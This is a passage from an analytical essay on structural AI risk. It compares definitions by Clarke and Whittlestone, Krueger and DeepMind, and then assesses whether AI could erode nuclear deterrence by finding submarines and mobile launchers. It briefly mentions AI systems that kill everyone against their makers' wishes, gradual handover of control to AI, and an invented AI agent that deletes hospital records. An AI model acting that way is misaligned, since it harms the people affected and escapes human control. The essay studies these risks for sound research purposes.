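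A risk can have structural causes and still be within one person's power to prevent. If a president had to approve every missile launch, the risk of a launch would depend partly on that person's character. But the president might have only minutes to decide because of where a rival had put its missiles, which is a clear structural cause. The 2018 Uber crash may be another example, since engineers might have prevented it by resisting the pressure on them.

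The test can also make the opposite error and classify misuse as structural. If a thousand criminals use the same AI tool to steal money, arresting one of them leaves the risk about the same. But every theft is still deliberate misuse, and an ordinary remedy for misuse, such as withdrawing the tool, would affect all the thieves at once.

As a definition of structural risk, then, the changed-agent test excludes some risks with structural causes and includes some that are plainly misuse. It is more useful for choosing remedies, because it can identify cases where a policy of improving one actor would do little to reduce the risk. But nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so every result depends on assumptions about how the other actors would respond.

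### A category or a way of looking

People often speak of structural risk as a third category beside accidents and misuse. Clarke and Whittlestone instead treat structure as a perspective. They found the category confusing because many risks they thought of as accidents also had structural causes, such as a developer's incentive to skimp on safety.

Clarke and Whittlestone argue that it makes no sense to ask what proportion of the risk from AI is structural, since one can take a structural perspective on any risk. Suppose, for example, that an AI system has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident, mostly because its engineers are careless and their schedule is rushed. Better engineering alone would reduce the chance to 2%, and so would a relaxed schedule alone. Each remedy removes 80% of the risk, so if these percentages were shares of the risk, they would add up to 160%. The effect of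 each remedy is still clear, and Clarke and Whittlestone suggest asking instead how important structural causes are for a given risk and how much a change in incentives would reduce it compared with other measures.

They accept that someone could define structural risks as risks where structural causes are especially important. That category would have vague boundaries, and anyone using it would need to say so.

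*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), the largest attempt to count AI risks, shows the difficulty. It collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and coded most of them by cause, but it had no option for structural causes. It attributed 42% to AI systems and 38% to human decisions. It coded another 21% as "other", either because they come from the interaction of people and AI or because their cause was unclear. Competition between developers is one of 24 subdomains in a separate classification by subject.

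If a company releases an unsafe system because its rivals are close behind, someone classifying the risk could reasonably record a human decision as the cause and competition as the subject. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that assigning risks to humans or AI is a simplification. Their percentages describe how often earlier writers listed each kind of risk, not how likely or serious the risks are, so adding up entries in such a database would not show what share of AI risk is structural.

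Clarke and Whittlestone find two groups of cases useful, which match the two questions in the 2019 essay. They call one group "AI risks with structural causes". For example, a developer might trade safety for performance, or researchers might publish a language model for the sake of their reputations, and malicious people might then use it for mass misinformation. In some scenarios, companies and armies gradually hand control to AI systems because they could not otherwise stay competitive. This can happen without anyone being malicious or incompetent.

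The other group, "'non-AI' risks partly caused by AI", consists of harms whose immediate cause may have nothing to do with AI. If AI floods the internet with misinformation, people may trust less of what they read, and a country may then respond badly to a pandemic. AI could also speed up advances in biotechnology that later reach people who want to do damage. The group also includes nuclear instability, surveillance and monopoly, none of which requires malice.

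Clarke later doubted even this. The essay had said that the Uber crash could be "well-described" as an accident, but a reader objected that the engineers must have realised they were probably making the car less safe. Clarke replied that "partly" would have been a better word, and that the whole scheme now seemed mostly an unnecessary and confusing abstraction. Things go wrong because of bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, often in complicated mixtures, and sorting risks by which of these is "mostly" to blame leaves unclear what "mostly" means.

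The two groups still have a practical use, though the worry about labels is reasonable. If competition makes developers careless, a regulator can supervise them. But if AI makes nuclear forces vulnerable, supervising AI developers may do little, and officials in defence ministries need to act.

### Krueger's objection to "accident" and "misuse"

The AI researcher Krueger (2023) attacked the older division more directly in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster.) He objects that "accident" suggests an outcome nobody could have predicted, which excuses developers who should have known better. "Misuse" suggests that someone intended the disaster, but almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Krueger expects something in between. Most people are somewhat selfish, and some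 will accept a small chance of catastrophe in return for a large personal gain.

Suppose a developer can make a fortune by taking a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone. The developer faces a small risk of death for a huge reward, a bet some people accept, while the world's other 8 billion people face 8 million expected deaths for no reward. This is an externality like the one from Anil's spraying, and it exists even if the developer has no rivals. With only one such developer, the danger goes away when that developer becomes more careful, so it is not structural by the changed-agent test. Krueger, who compares AI to climate change and centres his argument on externalities, would probably call it structural.

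He also says that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, and recommends Clarke and Whittlestone's essay as a primer. They argue there that a claim of this form has no clear meaning. His point still makes sense if restated as a claim about remedies, that changing incentives would reduce the risk much more than making individual developers more careful.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the words have the opposite effect on him. To him, "accident" invites blame when a company releases a product and something goes wrong. For example, people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners accidents and blame Boeing for them. "Structural" sounds to him as if no person or organisation was at fault. Krueger called this a good point, but still worried that people who hear "accident" will tell developers to be more careful and overlook the incentives to be less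 careful.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, also denied that the word "accident" excuses anyone. He pointed out that a presidential commission on "the Accident at Three Mile Island", a partial meltdown at an American nuclear power plant in 1979, assigned plenty of blame. Byrnes wanted to keep some way to distinguish an AI that kills everyone against its makers' wishes from one that does so because its makers wanted it to. He said newcomers tend to assume that warnings about AI refer to the second case, even after he has repeatedly told them otherwise.

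Much of this dispute is about the word "accident", which different fields use differently. In the discussion under Krueger's post, one commenter reported that road-safety specialists are abandoning the word because it suggests that nobody is at fault, while another noted that people in aviation use it for any unplanned loss. Byrnes came to agree with Krueger about the division between accident and misuse. He imagined a war in which each side's AI does what its generals want and humanity dies in the crossfire. The war is neither an accident nor misuse by his definitions, because the systems behave as their designers intended and neither side need be malicious.

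Shah's Boeing example also exposes a weakness in the 2019 essay. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe people who work on accidents as mainly interested in interpretable and robust algorithms. That may have been true of machine-learning researchers, but specialists in industrial disasters had studied organisations for decades. The sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", for instance, explains failures by the complexity of a system and the tight links between its parts. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies this literature to AI, organisations underestimate risk partly because people conceal it in response to incentives, or follow risk-management procedures without reducing risk.

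*Unsafe at any AUC* also describes an American medical algorithm that estimated patients' needs from their healthcare spending. Black patients spend far less than others with equivalent conditions, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Its developers were explicitly worried about bias but still missed this error. Social inequality caused it through the data. That inequality gave the developers no incentive to be careless, and they could have corrected the error themselves by choosing a different measure. Structural causes therefore include more than incentives, and some have simple technical remedies.

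### Degrees of fault

One commenter suggested replacing "accident" with "recklessness". Rob Bensinger, who also works on AI risk, answered that researchers who don't feel reckless would conclude that the warning was about somebody else. The law distinguishes more degrees of fault. Krueger included this scale in his post, and a commenter set it out under Clarke and Whittlestone's essay. The right-hand column applies it to an invented company whose AI agent deletes a hospital's records.

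| Degree of fault | What the person wanted or knew | The company and the records |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Wanted the harm | It wanted to destroy the records |
| Oblique intent | Wanted something else but knew the harm would follow | It wanted to free up storage and knew the agent would delete them |
| Recklessness | Knew that the harm might follow | It had seen such deletions in tests and released the agent anyway |
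| Negligence | Should have known that the harm might follow | It skipped the tests that would have revealed the problem |
| Accident | Could not have been expected to know | It tested thoroughly and met a fault that nobody could have foreseen |

"Misuse" corresponds roughly to intent, and "accident" in the strict legal sense is at the other end. Most of the people Krueger worries about fall between the two. They know, or should know, that they are risking other people's lives for some other benefit.

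The scale measures the fault of one person or company at a time. If a rival's early release leads ten companies to cut their testing short, a court could find all ten reckless, but its verdicts would not explain why they all became reckless in the same month. Explaining that requires knowing how their situation changed. An investigator can use both kinds of analysis on the same event without contradiction.

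### Whether structure excuses individuals

A structural explanation can still serve as an excuse. *No One to Blame* (2026), a study of why it is hard to hold anyone accountable for AI, describes how responsibility can spread across teams and levels of management until nobody is answerable for a bad outcome. It also lists blame deflection, in which people actively shift responsibility to others. People could easily do this by claiming that the market forced their decision.

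The changed-agent test doesn't excuse people whose own restraint would have made little difference. If it did, all thousand farmers in the valley would be innocent, although together they poisoned the water. The test measures how much good it would do to change one person. How much that person is to blame depends instead on what they knew and what they would have lost by making a safer choice. An engineer who would have been fired for objecting has a better excuse than an executive who would have lost part of a bonus.

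Responsibility and structural pressure often fall on the same people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and see the group's answers in between. The study concludes that, without outside constraints, the actors its 272 experts held most responsible for addressing AI risks have structural reasons not to do so. This suggests that telling those actors about their responsibility will not be enough, though it does not suggest that they are less responsible.

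Blame is also part of the structure, because it changes incentives. If courts make companies pay for the harm they cause, a dangerous shortcut becomes less profitable, and a company that expects to be excused has more reason to take it. Excusing everyone who acted under competitive pressure would therefore increase the pressure on the next person.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies large-scale harms by accountability. If no unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for creating the technology, the harm counts as "diffusion of responsibility". If there is such a group, the category depends on what the group expected and intended. Serious harm that a company anticipates as a side effect of pursuing profit, and allows, counts as "willful indifference".

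A company that releases a dangerous product because of competition could be classified under willful indifference and still be held responsible. That is reasonable for the company, but it hides the pressure that its competitors also face. Critch and Russell designed their questions to cover every possible case, but they warn that this does not make a classification useful, since sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also cover every case.

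Shared responsibility can also make an organisation safer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that sharing responsibility can support effective checks when everyone's role and power to intervene are clear, but becomes dangerous when important activity falls outside everyone's role. For example, requiring two officers to approve a launch is safer than requiring one, provided that each makes their own judgement instead of relying on the other's approval.

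### Later definitions

Despite these criticisms, people still often sort risks into accidents and misuse, as *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes. But the paper treats intent as only one of several dimensions of a risk. Another is whether the harm came from an AI system's competence or its incompetence. An analyst can describe one event along all of these dimensions, which suits Clarke and Whittlestone's view better than choosing a single category does.

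Other researchers have tried to define structural risk in its own right. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) proposes three classes. In "antecedent structural causes", something in society comes first, as when a race between companies leads one of them to release an untested model. In "antecedent AI system causes", the technology comes first, as when social media algorithms change what people believe. In "deleterious feedback loops", society and technology affect each other. For example, China's merging of civilian and military research increases American distrust, so the United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and China responds by speeding up its own chip industry.

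The first two classes are close to Clarke and Whittlestone's two groups. The third is a useful addition, because a feedback loop can make a small initial problem much worse, but it isn't really separate. Kilian writes that all structural risks involve feedback loops, and calls what came first a chicken-and-egg problem. He also lists the use of AI to design a biological weapon among the antecedent AI system causes, although it is a very clear case of misuse. Classes this broad make nearly every risk structural, so the word no longer helps to tell risks apart.

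Kilian cites both Krueger and Clarke as believing that most AI risks are structural. Krueger does believe this, but Clarke's essay argues against making such claims at all. Kilian concedes that structural risk may be clearer as a perspective.

Google DeepMind adopted a narrower meaning of structural risk. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) divide the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks) into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They stress that the four areas overlap and do not cover everything. The lead author is the Rohin Shah who replied to Krueger, and Dafoe is a co-author.

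Their summary defines structural risks as harms that arise when several people, organisations or AI systems interact, and that nobody could have averted just by changing one person's behaviour or fixing one system's goals or safeguards. This extends the changed-agent test to machines. Later, the same report defines them differently, as harms that no human or AI intends and whose cause develops slowly enough that in principle there is "plenty of time to counteract it".

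The two definitions cover different risks. One of the report's examples is that AI companions may distract people from real relationships. Nobody intends this and it happens gradually, so it meets the later definition. But a user could often prevent the harm by spending less time with the companion, so it may not meet the earlier one.

The slow-onset condition is meant to separate structural risks from mistakes, in which a short series of outputs does damage before anything in society can change. The problem is that the result can depend on which cause is chosen. Suppose that over ten years AI makes it steadily easier to find one country's missiles and submarines, until its leaders fear that they could not retaliate after an attack. Then fighting breaks out on the border, and they have an hour to decide whether to fire first, although nobody wants a nuclear war. The risk is structural if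 its cause is the ten years of better tracking, since there was plenty of time to counteract it. But if the cause is the decision made in that hour, the definition excludes the leading example in Dafoe's 2019 essay.

It seems more sensible to count the ten years, as one would count the weeks of snowfall before an avalanche. But then the condition no longer separates structural risks from mistakes, as it was meant to, because many mistakes also have slow background causes. For example, a self-driving car's fatal error may take only a second but follow months in which its makers were under pressure to impress investors.

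The background may also change quickly. A sudden technical advance could expose a country's submarines within weeks. Critch argues that robust agent-agnostic processes can arise at any speed, and he and Russell give the "flash crash" of 2010 as a harm for which nobody in particular was responsible. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted and briefly wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. Plenty of time may not help much anyway, since a thousand farmers with ten years to reach an agreement would each still have a reason to spray.

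Differences in definition also explain some seemingly contradictory statements about how much structural risk there is. Krueger called it the large majority of existential risk, while *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for AI agents, describes the structural risks of such agents as mostly theoretical so far. Both could be right, because Krueger was thinking of developers who take risks at everyone else's expense, while the study refers to the effects of replacing human operators on a large scale with AI agents that act faster and more alike, such as failures that spread through a critical industry.

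Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of the scope of their report because each tends to need its own approach, and many need new norms or institutions that an AI developer can't create alone. They focus on misuse and misalignment, where a developer can do technical work on its own systems. But they also note that if one developer blocks dangerous requests and others don't, an attacker can switch to another system. Changing one system's safety controls would not prevent that harm, so by the definition in the report's summary, much misuse is also structural.

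## Nuclear deterrence and the fear of losing the ability to retaliate

In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's nuclear example, AI makes war more likely without being used in the fighting. The argument depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. A state with this ability can deter a much stronger rival, because the rival would lose cities however well its attack went.

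*The Future of Submarine Second Strike and the Balance of Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who distinguished a balance of terror in which either side can obliterate the other from one in which "both sides have the capacity no matter who strikes first". When a surprise attack would destroy most of the other side's weapons, each government has to worry about who will fire first, but firing first achieves nothing if enough weapons would survive to retaliate.

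Nuclear states protect their weapons in different ways. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described some of them in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The United States has missiles in hardened silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks that drive between hiding places. Winter-Levy said the United States has no such trucks because the public would not accept nuclear missiles on its roads.

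Lalwani listed three ways to take away a rival's second-strike capability. An attacker could destroy all the rival's weapons at once, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could disable the network leaders use to order a launch. Or it could build defences good enough to stop whatever weapons survived.

### The arithmetic of striking first

In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's scenario, AI improves data collection and processing, so a state can track more of its rival's weapons. The rival's forces become less secure, or seem to. In a crisis, each government fears that the other will attack while it has the chance, and even a state with purely defensive aims has a reason to escalate first.

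As with the two states that could mobilise, invented numbers can show how suspicious a state must be before it attacks. Suppose that a state suffers 100 units of harm if it is struck first, *D* units if it strikes first, and none if there is peace. Most of *D* comes from the rival retaliating with the weapons that the attack missed. If the state puts the chance of an imminent attack at *p*, its expected harm from waiting is 100*p*. Its harm from striking is *D*, whether or not the rival was about to attack. The state therefore prefers to strike when *p* is greater than *D*/100.

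If the rival's forces are secure, a first strike leaves most of them intact, and *D* might be 95. The government would then have to be more than 95% sure that the rival would attack before it preferred to strike first. If it could find and destroy most of the rival's weapons, *D* might be 30, and it would prefer to strike once it was more than 30% sure. The government in this example would attack only to reduce its own losses. It could use missiles from the 1980s, since the AI matters only for working out where to aim them.

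Schelling's book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) explains how such fears reinforce each other. A householder with a gun comes downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would rather the burglar left quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other is thinking the same thing.

Suppose *D* is 30 for both of two rival states, and the first sees a 20% chance that the second has already decided to attack. If the second has not, the first sees a 20% chance that it will attack out of fear. The total chance of an attack is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 36%, which is above the threshold of 30%, although either danger alone would be below it. If *D* were 95 for both states, fear would hardly ever cause an attack, so the first state's estimate would stay close to 20% and it would wait.

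Probably only one side would have a large lead in AI. In that case *D* falls to 30 for the stronger state but stays near 95 for the weaker one, which would still suffer terrible retaliation if it started a war. The stronger state therefore has more reason to strike first, even though the weaker one has more to fear. The weaker state would naturally respond by moving its weapons out of their bases or getting ready to launch them at the first warning. The stronger state may mistake this for preparation to attack, much as Germany had to react to Russia's precautions in 1914.

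All this depends on how far AI can reduce *D*. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably hold, though they stress how uncertain any forecast is. An attacker would have to find its opponent's submarines, trucks and silos and destroy them all at nearly the same moment, with no chance to rehearse, while the opponent did everything possible to hide them.

### Submarines

Submarines are the hardest target. American ones have tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean to hide in. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines, which are very quiet. Stefanick (2025) notes in *Undersea nuclear forces* that a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

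AI could help find submarines by combining many faint signals. Winter-Levy mentioned sonar, detectors that sense how a steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and satellite radar to look for wakes on the surface. Underwater drones could carry some of the sensors. But making any such system more sensitive, so that it misses fewer submarines, also makes it mistake noise for a submarine more often. A search of a large sea can involve millions of decisions an hour about whether a signal is a submarine, and only a handful of real submarines, so engineers have to turn the sensitivity down, and the software then misses weak signals. Stefanick found that published systems based on deep neural networks still perform worse when the signal is weak compared with the background noise.

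Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, also calculated how long a search would take. In his example, ten American attack submarines hunt five Russian or Chinese missile submarines. Each missile submarine patrols its own area of 600,000 square kilometres, and the Americans know the boundaries. Two hunters search each area at 10 kilometres an hour and detect every submarine within 10 kilometres, with no false alarms. Together they sweep 400 square kilometres an hour, so they cover the area in about 63 days.

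That would be enough to find a target that stayed still. But a moving target may slip into water that the hunters have already searched, so the chance of having found it after *t* days is roughly 1 − *e*^(−*t*/63). This reaches about 95% after 180 days. The chance of having found all five is only about 10% after 60 days, and 0.95⁵, or 77%, after 180 days.

These assumptions are generous to the hunters, because nobody attacks them, jams their sonar, or misleads them by playing recordings of submarines. Searching for Russian and Chinese submarines at the same time would take 20 of the US Navy's roughly 50 attack submarines, and the navy would badly need those 20 elsewhere in a war. American missile submarines would be even harder to find, because their patrol areas are about ten times as large. Stefanick concludes that missile submarines are likely to remain reliable second-strike forces for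 the next 20 years and beyond.

If AI improved sensors enough to double the detection range in Stefanick's example to 20 kilometres, the chance of finding all five submarines within 60 days would rise from about 10% to about 45%. The search would still be more likely to miss at least one submarine than to find them all, even with nobody resisting it.

Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. Of these, only AI that processes the sound from passive sonar can improve detection, and Sanchez expects the improvement to be gradual. He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades.

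Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is more optimistic that satellites could find submarines. He notes that radar can sometimes detect a moving submarine's wake, and that laser pulses can reveal a submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Underwater drones could then follow it. But Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, give reasons to doubt that radar would work. A fast submarine near the surface makes waves 10 to 20 centimetres high. A satellite might detect them if it focused on the right patch of sea, but that would require already knowing where the submarine was. A submarine travelling at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable waves. Lasers don't rely on waves, but they couldn't detect a submarine under cloud.

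A method that is very likely to find any given submarine can still be quite likely to miss at least one submarine in a fleet. The table gives the chance of destroying a whole fleet if the attacker's chances against each submarine are independent.

| Chance against each submarine | All five destroyed | All ten destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

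If an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and those chances are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one escapes. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. In practice the chances may not be independent, for example if one kind of decoy fools the attacker's entire system. The chance of destroying the whole fleet could then be as high as 95%, but a failed attack could leave all ten submarines intact.

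No sane government would take a 40% risk of nuclear retaliation in peacetime, but one that already expects an attack might. Suppose the harm to the attacker would be 10 if the strike succeeded completely, because of fallout and the hostility of other countries, and 95 if it missed even one submarine. Then *D* is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 95, or 44, and the government would prefer to strike if it put the chance of being attacked above 44%. Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument therefore applies more strongly to a surprise attack in peacetime than to the crisis Zwetsloot and Dafoe had in mind.

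Strategists also disagree about how much it would matter if a first strike missed one submarine. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would make little difference, since the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. On that view, *D* stays high until almost the last weapon is gone. The US government has long preferred "damage limitation", which treats losing two cities as very different from losing 20, so *D* falls with every weapon destroyed. A leader who holds this second view would feel some of the pressure to strike first long before AI made a perfect strike possible.

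Submarines have not always been so safe. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines. They were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. China may now have a similar problem. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* describes China's missile submarines as far noisier than American and Russian ones, and says China keeps only one of its six at sea at a time. But Stefanick quotes a retired US naval intelligence officer who told Congress in 2018 that Chinese submarines were not loud enough for the Navy to be sure of finding them in a crisis. There is much better evidence that America's submarines are safe than that China's are.

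### Mobile launchers

Missile trucks look like a better target for AI. Satellites and other sources already collect more data than human analysts can read, and photographs of the trucks are easy to find because governments display them in parades. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *The Increasingly Automated Hunt for Mobile Missile Launchers* reports that Robert Work, when he was deputy defense secretary, described teaching a machine to look for a vehicle 15 metres long and 4.7 metres wide.

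The attacker does not need a truck's exact position, because it can bombard the whole area where the truck might be. The size of that area depends on how long the truck has been out of sight. A truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour can travel 10 kilometres in ten minutes, so after a ten-minute gap it could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres, if the roads allow. Doubling either the gap or the truck's speed quadruples that area. AI helps the attacker by shortening the gaps and narrowing the search, and the defender can respond by driving faster.

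Ordinary satellite cameras are not enough because they need daylight and fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran checked the weather at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases and found that a satellite could have seen all four at once for less than 1% of the year. Radar works at night and through clouds, but it used to be very expensive. In 2007, the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 large radar satellites would cost $66 billion to $95 billion to build and run for 20 years.

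A Finnish company, ICEYE, now builds small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each. Each can survey about a hundredth as much ground as one of the 21 large satellites in the 2007 study, so about 2,100 of them would survey as much as all 21, at a cost of roughly $10 billion to $20 billion before launch. The cost of satellites will therefore probably not protect mobile launchers for long.

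Countermeasures may protect missile trucks for longer. In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, MacDonald simulated radar satellites that hunt for these trucks. He found that a working system would need at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and that countries could defeat it with methods that are cheap or that they already have. Lalwani's examples of countermeasures include nets over roads and decoy vehicles, and she relied on MacDonald's later work for some of them. In a war, the defender could also shoot down satellites and move its trucks while the attacker couldn't see them.

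Making a real launcher look ordinary can be even more effective. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile launcher that looked exactly like a common lorry. Hundreds of thousands of these lorries were on Soviet roads, and Fetter and Sankaran think no satellite image could have picked out the launcher. Russia already uses electronic warfare to protect its mobile missiles, according to Forecast International's *Discretion Assured* (2022). Satellites can also locate launchers by their radio signals, but AI could help the defender by generating fake transmissions. Fetter and Sankaran think a country could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for every real one.

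The attacker also can't be sure that its software will recognise a launcher in wartime, because the defender has no reason to reveal its best tricks beforehand. A state about to start a nuclear war has to be right the first time, because it can't learn from its mistakes as an army can in a long conventional war.

Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025, Operation Rising Lion, gives a rough idea of what an attack on mobile missiles can achieve. Israel had prepared for years and had smuggled attack drones into the country. It claims to have destroyed 120 missile launchers, a third of Iran's force. Iran's first two waves of retaliation consisted of 150 missiles, and the later ones of only tens. CSIS sees this as a warning to nuclear states, and it shows that an attacker can greatly weaken a mobile force. But by Israel's own count two-thirds of the launchers survived, enough to cause a catastrophe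 if their missiles had carried nuclear warheads.

CSIS also modelled an American nuclear attack on China. Very few of China's mobile missiles would survive in their peacetime garrisons. If China had dispersed them in time, up to 22 launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads might survive an attack in the 2030s. Those warheads could destroy many cities, but with so few, an American president might hope that missile defences could stop them.

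### Command networks and missile defence

An attacker could try to stop the order to fire instead of finding every weapon. The American command network consists of more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars and aircraft. Some countries have bunkers 700 metres underground, where even a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon might not reach them, and AI cannot do much to overcome that depth. Winter-Levy thinks that cyber operations are the most plausible way for AI to threaten these networks. Such operations might delay a response long enough for the attacker to destroy more weapons.

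Such an operation would be very risky. The attacker could not test its malware on the real network, because the other side might mistake the test for the start of a nuclear attack. It would also need to keep its access secret for months or years. Even complete success might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, with instructions in case the government has been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead.

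Missile defence would have to stop any missiles that survive a first strike. Missiles from Russia or China would reach the United States in about 30 minutes, travelling at 20 times the speed of sound. Pimpale's longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, says the current American system has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. Firing four at each warhead would give about a 96% chance of stopping it, but the interceptors would run out after 11 warheads. The chance of stopping all 11 would be about 63%.

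AI could help tell warheads from decoys, predict their paths and design better interceptors. The United States also plans to put interceptors in orbit as part of Golden Dome, a missile defence programme that President Trump ordered in January 2025. These interceptors could hit a missile while its engines are still burning, before it releases any decoys. But *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) estimates that this would take several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors and initially cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. The satellites would need regular replacement as they fell out of orbit, and Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures.

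The Pentagon and its contractors now also want to use orbiting interceptors against warheads that are coasting through space. Two MIT researchers object in Defense One's *Space-based interceptors make even less sense now* (2026) that decoys make interception at that stage very unlikely, because a light balloon travels on the same path as a heavy warhead in a vacuum.

A country facing a perfect missile shield could still deliver nuclear weapons by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly cross an ocean. A state could also smuggle small nuclear weapons into its rival's territory in advance.

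### Accuracy and the falling cost of attack

Lieber and Press (2017) argue that steady improvements in accuracy and remote sensing have made nuclear arsenals more vulnerable, and that arms reductions have added to the danger by leaving fewer targets for an attacker to destroy. Gottemoeller (2021), a former American arms negotiator, warned that sensors everywhere and better data analysis could make even moving missiles and submarines easy to detect. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) says that the United States and other countries are increasingly able to attack mobile nuclear forces.

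The argument about accuracy is very strong for silos. The distance at which an explosion can crush a silo grows with the cube root of the explosion's power, so if engineers halve the distance by which a missile misses, a warhead one-eighth as powerful can destroy the same silo. In CSIS's model, no Chinese silo survives an attack by accurate American warheads today, and only two or three missiles survive in 2035 even if China fills all its new silos. Smaller warheads also produce less fallout. Pimpale estimates that very accurate weapons could reduce the deaths from a disarming attack from millions to tens of thousands, which might make leaders more willing to order one.

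Accurate weapons are no help against a submarine or truck that nobody can find. For those targets, Lieber and Press's argument depends on sensors improving faster than quieting, decoys and camouflage.

Pimpale tries to get around this problem by arguing that a successful first strike has always been physically possible but too expensive. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the side with the missiles can always afford to build more than the other can stop. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the advantage would reverse. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford thousands of radar satellites and perhaps 100,000 interceptors in space, while its rival still paid the old prices for new silos and submarines.

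His evidence comes from the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales another 21% or 22%. Most of this is office work that AI could do. The remaining 31% to 51% is the cost of producing what they sell, which includes materials, welding and assembly as well as engineers' time.

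These figures do not support a reversal as large as the one in Pimpale's example, where the price falls a hundredfold. If AI did all the research and office work for free, the companies' costs would fall to between a third and a half of what they are now. Pimpale forecasts a roughly tenfold fall, which would also require a large cut in production costs and would only bring the cost of an interceptor down to that of a missile.

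Pimpale's partial answer is that components are also expensive mainly because of design and testing. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. If the same is true of most components, savings could accumulate through the whole supply chain. But decoys and nets would still be cheap, and an attacker can't overcome a trick it doesn't know about by spending more.

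His longer essay also assumes a surprise attack in peacetime, which avoids much of the difficulty of finding mobile launchers. Most trucks would be in their garrisons and most submarines in port, so the attacker would have to track only a few submarines at sea. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in less than ten minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a response. This scenario is plausible and fits CSIS's results for China. But it would be a deliberate act of aggression, unlike the frightened pre-emption in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's scenario, and the victim could make it much harder by keeping more of its forces on the move.

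How quickly states adapt may matter more than which side eventually has the advantage. Pimpale thinks a country with a sufficient lead in AI could acquire the ability to disarm its rival in two to five years, sometime in the mid-2030s, and could answer each countermeasure faster than the rival could invent another. His timetable has AI doing multi-day software tasks on its own in the early 2030s, which looks too slow, since AI agents already often finish tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. But satellites and interceptors still take time to build and launch, and rivals can watch this happening.

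Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress in AI could open dangerous "windows of vulnerability" before other states adapt. Winter-Levy is particularly concerned about software that gets more out of data a state already collects. Rivals would see no new satellites or sensors, so they might not know they needed to respond.

### Fear without a breakthrough

Both *D* and *p* in the first-strike calculation are beliefs. A government that wrongly thinks it can find its rival's weapons has the same reason to strike as one that can. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* therefore treats progress in AI and beliefs about that progress as separate influences on the risks countries will take with nuclear weapons.

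Still, a false belief of this kind would probably not be enough to make a state strike first. Lalwani asks whether an American president would trust an AI system that claimed to know with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Nobody could test the claim without starting a war. Leaders also have other reasons for restraint. For several years only the United States had nuclear weapons, but it did not use them to disarm the Soviet Union, partly because American leaders thought the public would not tolerate it.

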